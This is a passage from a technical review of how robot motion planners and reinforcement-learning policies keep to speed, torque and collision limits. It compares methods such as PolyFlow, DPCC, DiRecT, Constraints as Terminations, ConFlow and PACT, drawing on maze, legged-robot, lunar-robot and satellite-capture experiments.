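$$x_{\text{new}} = x+\gamma\,(z^*-x) = (1-\gamma)\,x+\gamma z^*.$$

For example, suppose a policy outputs a velocity with a limit of 1 on each axis. Moving from (0.5, 0) in the direction (1, 1) reaches the first axis's limit at (1, 0.5). With $\gamma=0.6$, the update goes 60% of the way there, to (0.8, 0.3). The update always gives a weighted average of two permitted points, so if the permitted set is convex, the result is also permitted, however badly the network was trained.

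Ma and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained network would tend to stay inside anyway. Each training path runs straight from a starting point $x_0$ to a demonstration $x_1$ in $T$ equal steps, so convexity keeps it inside if both ends are permitted. Several such paths may pass through the same point $x$, and the ideal network outputs the average of their moves. Its next point is therefore an average of permitted points:

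$$x+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_1-x_0}{T}\,\Big|\,x\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[x+\frac{x_1-x_0}{T}\,\Big|\,x\right].$$

This second proof assumes that the demonstrations stay within the limits and that the network is exact. Most of Ma and colleagues' experiments meet neither condition, so the guarantee in those experiments depends on the ray shooting.

It also depends on computing the distance to the nearest wall exactly. In one test, Ma and colleagues replaced the minimum distance with a smooth weighted average of the distances, which can be larger than the distance to the nearest wall. The share of plans within the limits fell from 100% to 70.5%. The worst run broke a limit on 39.6% of its steps, but only by a tiny amount.

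### Clean data and finer integration

Ma and colleagues used a maze to test whether better data or finer integration could make an ordinary flow-matching planner safe. After recording 1,000 demonstrations, they narrowed the corridors by 0.4 metres so that some demonstrations would hit a wall. The limits in the maze are on position, but fitting and integration errors also occur in planners with a speed cap.

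| Planner | Training data | Integration | Plans without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | All demonstrations | 200 steps | 76.5% |
| Plain flow | All demonstrations | 10 steps | 84.5% |
| Plain flow | Safe demonstrations only | 10 steps | 96.5% |
| Plain flow, trained longer | Safe demonstrations only | 10 Runge–Kutta steps | 75.5% |
| Plain flow, trained longer | Safe demonstrations only | 100, 200 or 500 Runge–Kutta steps | 94.5% |
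| Plain flow, trained longer | Safe demonstrations only | Fine steps to $t=0.9$, then one jump | 79.0% |
| PolyFlow | All demonstrations | 10 steps | 100% |

Removing the unsafe demonstrations eliminated most, but not all, of the collisions. Finer integration helped up to 100 integration steps but no further, so the remaining 5.5% of unsafe plans come from the network's imperfect fit. Training for a million steps instead of ten thousand did not remove them. The rates appear to come from batches of 200 plans, so the gap between 94.5% and 96.5% is four plans and could easily be due to chance.

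The Runge–Kutta method evaluates the network four times per step and is normally more accurate than simple straight steps. But with ten steps, it produced far more collisions than the shorter-trained planner did with its standard integration. This may be because it also evaluates the field at the end of sampling, where the field can be steep, though Ma and colleagues did not test this. They say overshooting near a boundary caused the drop to 79.0% after the final jump.

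Some barrier-function methods produced far fewer safe plans with ten steps than with 200. The share of safe plans fell from 96.5% to 53% for SafeFlow and from 94.5% to zero for TVS, a variant of SafeDiffuser, but stayed at 98% to 99% for RoS, another variant. Ma and colleagues explain that a maze imposes many constraints at once, so the software often has to relax some of them with slack variables.

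PolyFlow had an easier geometric problem than the barrier-function methods. The open space of a maze is not convex, so Ma and colleagues divided it into overlapping rectangles and assigned one to each waypoint, which settled part of the route in advance. The barrier-function methods were given the obstacles as rounded shapes and had to find a route between them.

### Planned and executed motion in legged bodies

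Ma and colleagues' tests on simulated legged bodies come closer to a speed cap. The harder version of the one-legged hopper task limits the torso's vertical speed $v_z$ to 2.5 metres per second in either direction, requires a height $z$ of at least 0.8 metres, and bounds height and speed together by

$$z+0.01\,v_z\le 1.5.$$

The two-legged walker has a vertical speed limit of 1.4 metres per second and similar height limits. The half-cheetah's limits apply to its motor torques, such as a cap of 1.2 on the combined output of each leg's thigh and knee motors.

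The controllers replan as the body moves. The table shows the share of generated plans that satisfy every limit alongside the results of ten runs. The excess is a ratio, and the returns measure how well the body performed its task.

| Body and method | Plans within all limits | Steps over a limit in the worst run | Largest excess | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, plain flow | 0.5% | 35.0% | 0.456 | 2,450 |
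| Hopper, PolyFlow | 100% | 33.0% | 0.137 | 2,949 |
| Hopper, SafeFlow | 100% | 31.9% | 0.325 | 2,397 |
| Hopper, SafeDiffuser | 100% | 22.4% | 0.256 | 937 |
| Walker, plain flow | 70.5% | 2.3% | 0.534 | 5,895 |
| Walker, PolyFlow | 100% | 4.3% | 0.484 | 5,981 |
| Walker, SafeFlow | 100% | 2.0% | 0.513 | 5,961 |
| Walker, SafeDiffuser | 100% | 6.9% | 1.393 | 5,716 |
| Half-cheetah, plain flow | 0% | 68.9% | 1.815 | 724 |
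| Half-cheetah, PolyFlow | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2,977 |
| Half-cheetah, SafeFlow | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2,034 |
| Half-cheetah, SafeDiffuser | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2,083 |

The 0.5% pass rate for plain flow reflects how strict the limits are more than how good the network is. In the easier version of the task, where the only limit is a looser bound on height and speed together, 75.5% of the plain planner's plans passed. The results don't separate speed violations from height violations.

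For the hopper and the walker, plans that broke no limits did little to reduce the time spent over a limit. PolyFlow cut the hopper's largest excess by 70%, but the hopper's worst run still broke a limit on a third of the steps. For the walker, the share of steps over a limit in the worst run rose from 2.3% to 4.3%. These figures are the extremes of only ten runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

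A plan in these tasks lists future states and the actions that should produce them. The correction changes the states, but the robot carries out the actions, which may not match the corrected states. For example, lowering a planned vertical speed from 2.8 to 2.4 metres per second does not change the robot's motion if the motor torques stay the same.

A limit may also be impossible to keep by the time the planner reacts to it. A hopper that falls 0.4 metres lands at about 2.8 metres per second, and its motors can barely slow it in the air. To land more slowly, it has to jump lower. A planner that only sets the speeds in the next few states to permitted values can produce a descent that is physically impossible.

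The half-cheetah's limits apply to its actions, which the simulator executes exactly as the planner outputs them, and every constrained method eliminated violations. A cap on commanded velocity would work the same way, but the actual velocity could still exceed the cap.

The constraints did not reduce task performance in these tests, except that SafeDiffuser's reduced it on the hopper and, slightly, on the walker. On the half-cheetah, PolyFlow's return was four times that of plain flow. Ma and colleagues suggest that the unsafe recordings also tended to show poor performance, so that excluding unsafe actions steered the planner towards better behaviour. If so, the constraints would reduce performance with a dataset whose fastest runs are its best. PolyFlow's return was also higher on the hopper, but that gain is uncertain because returns varied between runs with a standard deviation of about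 800.

### Limits introduced after training

Römer and colleagues' method, DPCC, makes the planned states and actions agree. At every denoising pass, it projects the plan onto the set of plans that satisfy the limits and follow a model of the robot's motion, $s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k)$. In their simulated task, an arm moves its hand between six pillars to a finish line. The state consists of the hand's current and desired positions, and the action is a commanded velocity. The model adds the commanded velocity times the time step to both positions.

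Römer and colleagues trained the planner on 96 demonstrations, then added areas that the hand must not enter. They tested three sets of areas, each avoided by only 4% to 10% of the demonstrations. The velocity limits came from the range of the demonstrated actions, so the experiment tested DPCC with new position limits but not with changed velocity limits, which Römer and colleagues also name as a use for it.

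To allow for errors in the simple motion model, DPCC shrinks the permitted region by a safety margin $\gamma$, the largest expected distance between the predicted and the true next state. The resulting guarantee holds only if a permitted plan exists at every step, the solver finds it, and $\gamma$ is correct. Römer and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from 100 runs. The margin applies to states but not to commanded velocities, because the planner chooses those directly.

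The table shows the share of runs that reached the finish line without breaking a limit.

| Correction | Without a margin | With a margin | Time steps to finish, with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | – | 77 (no margin) |
| Guidance | 9% | 13% | 76 |
| Projection at every pass, without the motion model | 7% | 7% | 76 |
| Projection at the end, with the motion model | 32% | 96% | 79 |
| DPCC: projection at every pass, with the motion model | 49% | 98% | 69 |

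The motion model and the margin made the largest difference. Without the model, projecting at every pass was no better than doing nothing, for the same reason that the hopper's perfect plans failed. With both the model and the margin in place, the timing of the projection hardly affected safety. The gap between 96% and 98% is about three runs out of 150 (five trained networks, ten tests each, on three sets of areas). Projecting at every pass did, however, get the hand to the finish line in about 13% fewer steps.

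The model doesn't have to be exact. When Römer and colleagues gave it a time step twice the true length, 95% of runs still succeeded. At four times the true length, 77% succeeded, and the hand took more than twice as many steps to arrive.

### Whether repeated projection distorts the plan

Giaretta and colleagues object to projecting unfinished plans because the limits apply only to the finished one. Noise between waypoints makes an unfinished plan look far too fast even when the underlying clean plan is slow. For example, suppose positions are scaled to between −1 and 1, the cap allows a change of 0.05 between waypoints, and each waypoint has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The noise alone then gives the differences between neighbouring waypoints a standard deviation of 0.85, and about 95% of steps exceed the cap. Projection removes most of this noise, so the network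 has to continue from an input unlike any it was trained on.

Giaretta and colleagues' maze tests support the objection. With the broader arrangement of extra obstacles, projection at every pass and the RoS variant of SafeDiffuser always produced plans that avoided those obstacles. But only 22% and 4% of the executed runs, respectively, avoided them, compared with 97% for DiRecT. The constrained plans had often left the demonstrated routes and passed through the maze's own walls, where the ball could not follow. The planner had learned about the walls only from the demonstrations, so a correction that moved a plan away from the demonstrated routes could also take it through a wall.

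DPCC's results are the best evidence for repeated projection. Römer and colleagues argue that a single projection at the end doesn't account for how plausible the corrected plan is, while repeated projection lets the network repair the plan in later passes. They show that, for convex limits, a slightly different version that projects before adding each pass's noise approximately samples from the learned plans restricted to the permitted ones. Their test used non-convex limits, which this theory does not strictly cover, but DPCC's plans were safe and reached the goal quickly.

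Giaretta and colleagues used the same arm and pillars but different extra limits. Projection at every pass kept the limits in 77% of runs, guidance in 88%, and DiRecT in all 100. Römer and colleagues had instead found projection better than guidance, which almost always failed. The two studies differ in their limits, solvers and tuning, so neither ranking is likely to hold generally. Giaretta and colleagues' projection baseline included a motion model but, as they describe it, no safety margin. Adding a margin doubled DPCC's success, so it might also have brought this baseline much closer to DiRecT.

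Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, also object to late corrections, because a planner that doesn't account for the safety software may propose a plan that the software cannot repair. Suppose the software can only slow a robot down along its planned path, and the planner picks the one of two routes that an obstacle will soon block. Slowing down won't get the robot to its goal. Jung and colleagues also write that corrections during sampling may give up hard guarantees or work only for simple limits, and that aggressive corrections can destroy what the planner learned.

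Their method, JM2D, generates the plan $x$ and the correction $k$ together. It gives each pair a weight

$$V(x,k)=e^{-J(x,k)/\lambda}\ \text{ if the pair satisfies the constraints, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $J$ is the cost of the correction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the cost counts. At each pass, JM2D draws several possible finished plans and several possible corrections, weights every pair, and steers the sampling towards the pairs with high weights. It needs only to evaluate the constraints, not their gradients. The weighting makes permitted pairs more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the software runs a final optimisation when the result breaks a constraint. Jung and colleagues report better task performance than with conventional safety filters and no loss of safety, on offline reinforcement-learning benchmarks and robot manipulation.

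### A speed cap on its own

In one of Giaretta and colleagues' experiments, two simulated agents each push a T-shaped block to a target. A penalty encourages them to take different paths, but the only hard constraint is a maximum speed, which the benchmark's designers had set at a 90% quantile. High speeds were therefore common enough for an unconstrained planner to exceed the limit often.

| Method | Samples within the speed cap | Task score | Time per sample batch (s) |
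|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, no cap | 65.5% | 0.928 | 0.14 |
| Diffusion policy with a path penalty, no cap | 59–63% | 0.907–0.921 | 0.14 |
| Projection at every pass | 100% | 0.890–0.898 | 0.49 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 0.913–0.924 | 0.37 |

The ranges cover two versions of the path penalty. Adding the penalty without a cap made speeding slightly more common, so a goal unrelated to speed can still affect the violation rate.

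Repeated projection and DiRecT both kept planned speeds within the cap in every sample. A speed cap on waypoints is much easier to enforce than a ban on collisions because it is convex and depends only on the plan. The remaining objection to repeated projection here is reduced task performance, and the loss was small. Projection scored about 0.03 below the unconstrained policy and DiRecT about 0.01 below, while the standard deviation of scores was roughly 0.2. The speeds come from the generated plans, so the result doesn't show how fast the agents moved.

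### Many robots under several speed caps

In a harder test, Giaretta and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on single robots to plan routes for 4 to 20 robots at once. The robots had to avoid each other and any obstacles and stay below a speed cap. The test covered four maps with three speed caps each, and the planners generated 128 candidate plans for each of 100 starting arrangements.

The *success rate* is the share of starting arrangements for which at least one of the 128 candidates is free of collisions. *Constraint safety* is the share of all candidates that satisfy both the collision limits and the speed cap. The two can differ enormously. With 20 robots on the Drop-Region map, where robots pause at delivery points, and the lowest cap, projecting once at the end had a success rate of 88% but a constraint safety of 3.1%. If 3.1% of candidates are safe and each is an independent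 draw, the chance that a batch of 128 contains at least one is

$$1-0.969^{128}\approx 98\%.$$

The high success rate is useful if the software can check all the candidates and pick a good one. For a robot that executes the first plan it gets, the relevant figure is the 3.1%.

The next table gives constraint safety with 20 robots. The Conveyor map has two narrow corridors. PCD-SHD, an earlier method, projects the plan onto the speed cap at every pass but discourages collisions only with a penalty.

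| Method | Drop-Region, cap 0.928 | Cap 1.13 | Cap 1.34 | Conveyor, cap 1.21 | Cap 1.46 | Cap 1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD-SHD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection at the end | 3.1% | 32.1% | 42.0% | 1.2% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| DiRecT | 97.7% | 96.3% | 94.1% | 72.4% | 86.5% | 87.3% |

PCD-SHD's plans averaged between 0.3 and 5.4 collisions each in these tests, and a single collision makes a plan count as unsafe. Its zeros therefore don't show that projection at every pass fails to enforce a speed cap. DiRecT treats collisions as well as speed as hard constraints, so the two methods differ both in when they correct a plan and in what they enforce, and the comparison doesn't separate those effects.

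Projection at the end is a better comparison, since it also enforces every limit. Its results improved greatly as the cap rose. A low cap leaves robots little room to speed up or fall back to avoid each other, so a finished plan with many conflicts is hard to repair. DiRecT can change the routes while they are still forming. It also uses far more computation, because it runs an optimiser throughout the second half of its 100 passes. Giaretta and colleagues gave the optimiser a fixed number of iterations, and they don't report whether a single projection with more iterations would do as well.

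DiRecT returns a safe plan only if its last optimisation finds one. On the Conveyor map with the highest cap, 12.7% of its plans broke a limit, although the average number of collisions rounded to zero. The published figures don't show which limit those plans broke, so some may have exceeded the cap.

A tight speed cap also made the robots follow the demonstrated traffic pattern less closely. On the Conveyor map with 20 robots, unconstrained plans scored 0.961 for following the pattern. DiRecT scored 0.815 with the lowest cap, 0.921 with the middle one and 0.965 with the highest. Projection at the end scored about the same as DiRecT at each cap, so the loss comes mainly from the cap rather than from how the planner enforces it.

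These tests cannot show how often an unconstrained planner exceeds the speed caps. On the Highways map with four robots, for example, the unconstrained planner's constraint safety is 16.2% under all three caps. If that figure counted speeding, it would normally be higher under looser caps, so the figures for that planner apparently cover only collisions.

### Computing time

A robot that plans half a second of motion at a time, like Moon and colleagues' Franka baseline, needs each new plan within about half a second. In Römer and colleagues' task, DPCC takes about 80 milliseconds per action, but it plans only eight steps ahead for a hand moving in two dimensions. On a version of the same task, the unconstrained planner took 0.22 seconds, DiRecT took 0.69, and projection at every pass took 1.37. The studies used different computers, so only times from the same study are strictly comparable.

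Harder problems take much longer. With 20 robots on the Drop-Region map, DiRecT took about 100 seconds per batch of 128 candidates, while projection at the end took 8. In the maze with the narrower gaps, DiRecT took 98 seconds per plan and SafeDiffuser took 385 to 1,424, depending on the variant. Planners this slow can prepare a route in advance but can't react to a person who steps in front of the robot.

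The computation JM2D requires grows quickly with the number of passes, because its basic algorithm completes the remaining passes each time it needs sample plans. A planner with 20 passes requires $20+19+\dots+1=210$ rounds of network evaluation instead of 20, and each round evaluates several plans.

PolyFlow avoids most of this slowdown. On the harder hopper task, it generated 200 plans in 0.08 seconds, while plain flow took 0.70 seconds, SafeDiffuser 2.1 and SafeFlow 15.1. PolyFlow was faster than plain flow because it used 10 steps instead of 200. Each of its steps took more than twice as long as one of plain flow's, and when both planners used 10 steps in the maze, the faster version of PolyFlow took 0.58 seconds and plain flow took 0.32.

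## Experiments that train the policy to keep the limit

Correcting plans during sampling makes every plan take longer to compute for as long as the robot operates. Training the policy to respect the limit moves that work to before deployment. The trained network then plans without the extra delay and can adapt the rest of the robot's movement to the limit, but no single output is guaranteed to stay within it. The number of remaining violations depends largely on how the training method penalizes them.

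### Fixed and adjusted penalties

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty $w$ from the reward on every step above the cap. Suppose a robot's reward is its speed divided by the cap, and its top speed is twice the cap. It earns 1 per step at the cap and $2-w$ at full speed. If $w$ is below 1, the best policy always runs at full speed, and if $w$ is above 1, it never exceeds the cap. This threshold scales with the reward, so a designer who doubles the reward for speed has to double the penalty too.

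Random variation in the policy's actions makes this switch more gradual. If speeds vary around the chosen mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best mean lies $z$ standard deviations below the cap, where $\varphi(z)=0.05/w$, $w$ is the penalty and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. A penalty of 2 gives a mean speed of 0.88 and violations on 0.9% of steps. A penalty of 20 lowers the mean to 0.84 and the violation rate to 0.07%, but no finite penalty brings the rate to zero.

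The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight during training. The designer sets a budget $b$ for the total cost of an episode, and the policy learns to maximise its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. After each batch of episodes, with average cost $\hat J_C$, the software updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-b)\big).$$

With a budget of 25 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, an average cost of 125 raises the weight by 1, and an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.2.

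The weight tends to overshoot because it accumulates past excesses. By the time the policy has slowed enough, the weight is higher than necessary and the policy slows further. The weight then falls until the policy speeds again, so the violation count at the end of training depends partly on where in this cycle training stops. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, give instability as one reason to avoid the method. Another is that it typically needs a separate network to estimate the future cost of each constraint.

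On Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, where speed earns reward, the weight on the cost may not settle. If it does, it settles where the policy commits as many violations as its budget allows. If the budget is zero, the weight can rise but never fall, because the cost is never negative, and it may grow so large that the policy barely moves.

Averaging over training runs can also hide violations. Suppose five runs of the same algorithm, differing only in random seed, end with costs of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 90. The mean meets the budget of 25, but one policy's cost is more than three times the budget. A mean cost on these tasks is hard to interpret without the spread over seeds.

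### Why an expected-cost budget permits violations

Even a single policy that meets its budget exactly can speed for long periods, because the budget limits the average cost per episode. Suppose the budget is 25 steps over the cap. A policy that keeps to the cap in 95 episodes out of 100 and exceeds it on 500 steps in each of the other five has an average cost of 25, so it passes. A policy that exceeds the cap on 26 steps in every episode fails, although its worst episode has far fewer steps over the cap.

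The formal definition of the budget also gives less weight to later violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 300 counts a twentieth as much as one at the start.

In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) object to budgets because a policy can concentrate its allowed violations wherever they increase reward most. A robot capturing a satellite could press too hard on impact and still meet its budget by keeping to the limit afterwards, but that one excessive force may already have broken the satellite or knocked it away.

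### Restricting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, applies the budget to every policy update. It chooses the update that raises the expected reward most while keeping the predicted cost within $b$ and the KL divergence between the new and old policies within a small limit $\delta$. If the current policy is over budget and no such update exists, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost.

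The prediction can be wrong, because the new policy visits different states from the old one. CPO's theory bounds the resulting cost by

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the last term is 140. If each violation costs 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. CPO may do much better in practice, but these settings provide no useful guarantee.

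Weight-space projection constrains the network's weights. After each training step, the software checks whether the new weights satisfy a safety condition. If they don't, it rejects the step or moves the weights to the nearest values that do.

The guarantee covers only the inputs for which the software checks the limit. For example, a policy with one weight might set the speed to $v=\theta x$, where the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the speed cap is 1. If the software checks recorded situations and the largest recorded input is 0.9, it accepts any $\theta$ up to 1.11. It would cut a training step to 1.3 back to 1.11, which makes every recorded situation safe, but at $x=1$ the policy would still exceed the cap by 11%. The designer can avoid this by checking $x=1$, the end of the range. The worst input to a deep network is hard to find, so a guarantee for all inputs requires a mathematical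 bound on the whole network.

The software could also check an update by running test episodes. Suppose it accepts any update that produces 100 episodes without a violation. A policy that speeds in 3% of episodes passes this test with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. Training may try thousands of updates, and about 48 of every 1,000 this bad would pass. The method also needs to start from a safe policy, since rejecting unsafe updates doesn't fix a policy that is already unsafe.

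### Termination of future reward

Both of the robot studies above use Constraints as Terminations (CaT), which makes a violation reduce all the reward that follows. Bokser and colleagues' training ends an episode at the first violation of a critical limit, but CaT can reduce the reward by degrees. If a quantity exceeds limit $i$ by $c_i^+$, CaT computes a termination probability

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

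where $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest violation of that limit during training. The designer chooses $p_i^{\max}$, which is 1 for a hard constraint and lower for a soft one. The software multiplies the current reward and all later reward by $1-\delta$, while the simulation itself can continue.

Suppose the cap is 0.25 metres per second, $p^{\max}$ is 25% and the largest recent excess, $c^{\max}$, is 0.2 metres per second. A robot moving at 0.30 metres per second then has a termination probability of 6.25% per step. After one second at 50 steps per second, only 4% of its later reward remains. At 0.255 metres per second, 73% would remain. Slight speeding therefore reduces later reward much less, and a policy will speed slightly if it gains enough reward by arriving sooner. As training reduces the largest violations, $c^{\max}$ shrinks and the same small excess leads to a higher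 termination probability.

The penalty at any moment depends only on the worst violation, which lets designers add constraints without retuning the others. However, a robot that is already well over its torque limit may receive no extra penalty for exceeding its speed limit.

CaT also works badly with ordinary penalties because, as Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues point out, multiplying the whole reward by $1-\delta$ shrinks any penalties in it. Suppose a robot is penalised 0.4 per step for using too much power. If it also speeds, with $\delta=0.25$, the penalty falls to 0.3. They therefore reward low power use instead of penalising high power use, so a violation always reduces the score.

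### The lunar robot

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested CaT on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, in lunar gravity. The policy outputs target positions for all 18 joints and must bring the hand to a given position and orientation. A soft constraint limits the speed of the robot's body to 0.25 metres per second. The team ran each trained policy in 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain and measured the simulated body's actual speed. The table gives the share of episode time spent in violation for three of the limits.

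| Constraints during training | Body speed above 0.25 m/s | Leg-joint speed above 30 rad/s | Knee torque above 35 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.58% | 0% | 0.006% |
| All except body speed | 21.79% | 0% | 0.001% |
| Hard constraints only | 22.66% | 4.89% | 13.92% |

The body-speed constraint roughly halved the time above the cap, from 2.2 seconds per episode to 1.2. The other soft constraints were enough to eliminate leg-joint speed violations, even without a limit on body speed. On hills, the fully constrained policy exceeded the body-speed cap 11.7% of the time at the easiest level and 15.1% at the hardest.

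The remaining violations come partly from the task. Targets lie up to 2.5 metres ahead, and a robot moving at the limit of 0.25 metres per second takes ten seconds to cover that distance. The policy earns the full reward for closeness once the body is 0.3 metres from the target, so the robot can stop a little short. But the farthest target is also off to one side, and approaching it at the limit still takes about 9.6 seconds, which leaves almost no time to position the hand. The policy also gains from hurrying to closer targets, because it earns reward for every step it spends near the target.

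Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore regard these violations as an expected compromise between obeying the cap and completing the task. Longer episodes or nearer targets would test this explanation, because they should make violations much rarer if it is correct. The study doesn't report how far the robot exceeded the cap, so the 11.58% could be mostly very small violations.

With 5,000 episodes, the percentages are precise for these particular policies. But each row covers only one trained policy, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary if the team repeated the training. A fourth policy, trained without a limit on how far the leg joints may deviate from their normal stance, exceeded the speed cap 12.78% of the time. The difference between 11.58% and 12.78% could easily come from the random seed, but a difference of ten points is less likely to.

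The robot broke none of the hard constraints, which cover falls, collisions and foot impacts, in 5,000 episodes, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.06% of episodes. Making the speed cap a hard constraint too would remove the small violations that incur little penalty, but the policy might then stop pursuing distant targets.

### The satellite capture

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that approaches a tumbling satellite, presses an arm against each side of it and stops its rotation. They ran 1,000 trials of 30 seconds each, and 99.5% succeeded. The next table shows the share of steps on which actual speeds exceeded each limit. The last column shows results from a repeat of the test with satellites that tumbled up to 2.6 times as fast as any in training.

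| Limit | When it applies | Trained range | Fastest tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite speed, 0.01 m/s | During contact | 2.25% | 13.20% |
| Satellite rotation, 0.02 rad/s | During contact | 3.55% | 26.79% |
| Spacecraft speed, 0.08 m/s | Always | 0.00% | 3.12% |
| Spacecraft rotation, 0.10 rad/s | Always | 0.01% | 5.14% |
| Spacecraft speed, 0.01 m/s | During contact | 1.43% | 28.72% |
| Spacecraft rotation, 0.01 rad/s | During contact | 2.99% | 37.65% |

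Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe the violations of the satellite limits as intended. The limits take effect when an arm touches the satellite, which is typically still rotating at about 0.24 radians per second, twelve times the rotation limit. The spacecraft can slow the satellite only by holding on to it, so nearly every capture has to begin with a violation. The constraint is meant to make the policy stop the rotation quickly. On average, the satellite exceeded its rotation limit for about 1.1 seconds per trial and its speed limit for 0.7 seconds.

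This explanation fits the rotation limit better than the speed limit. The satellite doesn't drift before contact, so any later drift above 0.01 metres per second comes from the arms pushing it. Some rotation violations also occur after the start. In all five failed trials, the policy first slowed the satellite's rotation to below 0.005 radians per second and then let it speed up again, and four of the five ended above the 0.02 limit. Counting violations from when the satellite first met the limit would separate these later violations from the unavoidable ones.

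The spacecraft's own limits are closer to ordinary speed caps. Its permitted speed drops from 0.08 to 0.01 metres per second at contact, like a road limit at a sign, so the policy has to slow down beforehand. A single constraint that applied the lower limit throughout would have too little effect, because the spacecraft approaches at about 0.1 metres per second, which would set $c^{\max}$ to 0.09. An excess of 0.01 during contact would then give a termination probability of only about 3%. With a separate constraint for contact and a $p^{\max}$ of 50%, the same excess gives a probability of up to 50%.

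The team confirmed that separate constraints matter by training a policy with a single constraint whose limit switched at contact, so both phases shared the same $c^{\max}$. Success fell to 23.8%, and the spacecraft's average final speed was 0.0137 metres per second, above its cap of 0.01.

Limits applied only during training may not hold in other conditions, as the last column of the table shows. When the satellite tumbled faster than in training, violations of the spacecraft's two contact caps rose to 29% and 38% of steps. Success fell only to 79.8%, so a policy can complete most of its tasks while often violating a limit. With satellites of 180 to 300 kilograms, up to twice the spacecraft's mass, success stayed at 99.2%, but violations of the two caps rose to about 10% and 11%.

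### Training generative policies

Diffusion and flow-matching policies learn from demonstrations, so there is usually no reward from which to subtract a penalty. The limit has to enter the training loss instead. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ConFlow*, change the direction that a flow-matching network learns to predict. For a demonstration $a$, noise $z$ and blend $a_t$, the usual target is $a-z$. ConFlow's target is

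$$a-z+\lambda\,M(a)\,\nabla C(a_t).$$

In the experiment, two robots must swap places on a 2D plane. $C$ falls when they get too close, so its gradient points in the direction that moves them apart. $M(a)$ is 1 if the demonstration contains a collision and 0 otherwise. The network therefore learns from unsafe demonstrations which way to move away from danger, while safe demonstrations keep their normal target. About 30% of the 10,000 demonstrations contained a collision.

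The published collision rates correspond to the following counts out of 256 generated plans. In the last column, guidance also pushed the robots apart during sampling.

| Training | Demonstrations | Collisions without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFlow | All | 4 | 1 |
| ConFlow | Safe only | 11 | 1 |
| Plain flow matching | Safe only | 8 | 5 |
| Plain flow matching | All | 14 | 69 |

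Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to avoid collisions by itself, but the difference between 4 collisions and 8 could easily be chance. When every demonstration is safe, $M(a)$ is always 0 and the constraint term has no effect, which may be why ConFlow did no better than plain flow matching in that case. Guidance helped three of the four networks but made the plain flow-matching network trained on all demonstrations far worse, so the effect of a correction during sampling can depend on what the network has learned.

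ConFlow addresses only collisions between the robots, but the noise it uses could also help with a speed cap. It replaces independent noise at each waypoint with smooth noise that already starts and ends in the right place, which cut the median of a roughness measure from 0.068 to 0.017. Smoother plans should contain fewer sudden jumps in speed, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure this.

Bouvier and colleagues' method, DDAT, applies a projection during both training and sampling. The network predicts a clean trajectory from a noisy one. When the noise is low enough, the software moves each predicted state into the set of states that the robot can reach from the previous one, and the loss compares this corrected trajectory with the demonstration. The network therefore learns to make predictions that are accurate after the correction.

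DDAT approximates the reachable set by simulating the most extreme combinations of motor commands and taking the region between the resulting states. A hopper with three motors has 8 such combinations, and a four-legged robot with twelve has 4,096. The region can include unreachable states when a foot hits the ground, because contact forces change abruptly. Correcting states one at a time can also make the trajectory drift increasingly far from the intended one, so Bouvier and colleagues use a reference trajectory to guide the projection. DDAT covers only the limits of the motors and the physics, not a software speed cap.

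### PACT's changes to a finished policy

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start with a finished diffusion policy $\mu$ and train it further without demonstrations or rewards. The policy runs in simulation, and a cost function $c$ measures how unsafe each action $a$ is in state $s$. The training then changes the network's denoising so that it approaches the policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}.$$

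This makes unsafe actions rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a policy speeds in 10% of its actions, each speeding action has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0. With $\lambda=3$, an ideal version of the method would reduce the rate to 0.55%. The actual method needs a cost that changes smoothly, so that the cost has a gradient. Unlike the Lagrangian method, PACT keeps its weights fixed, but applies them in small stages. Applying them in full at once made the policy forget its task.

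Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected cost doesn't rise from one stage to the next if training is exact. But the proof evaluates both policies in the states the old policy visits, so, like CPO's prediction, it doesn't cover new states that the changed policy may reach.

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on tasks in which two robot arms handle objects under limits on poking, alignment and rotation, but not speed. They report 31.0% fewer safety violations on average. In simulation, they applied PACT to four policies, including π0.5, on seven tasks. The average share of runs that broke at least one limit fell by about a third, from about 64% to 43%, and average task success rose from 46% to 69%. On four tasks with physical arms, they report a 36.0% improvement in the share of safe runs.

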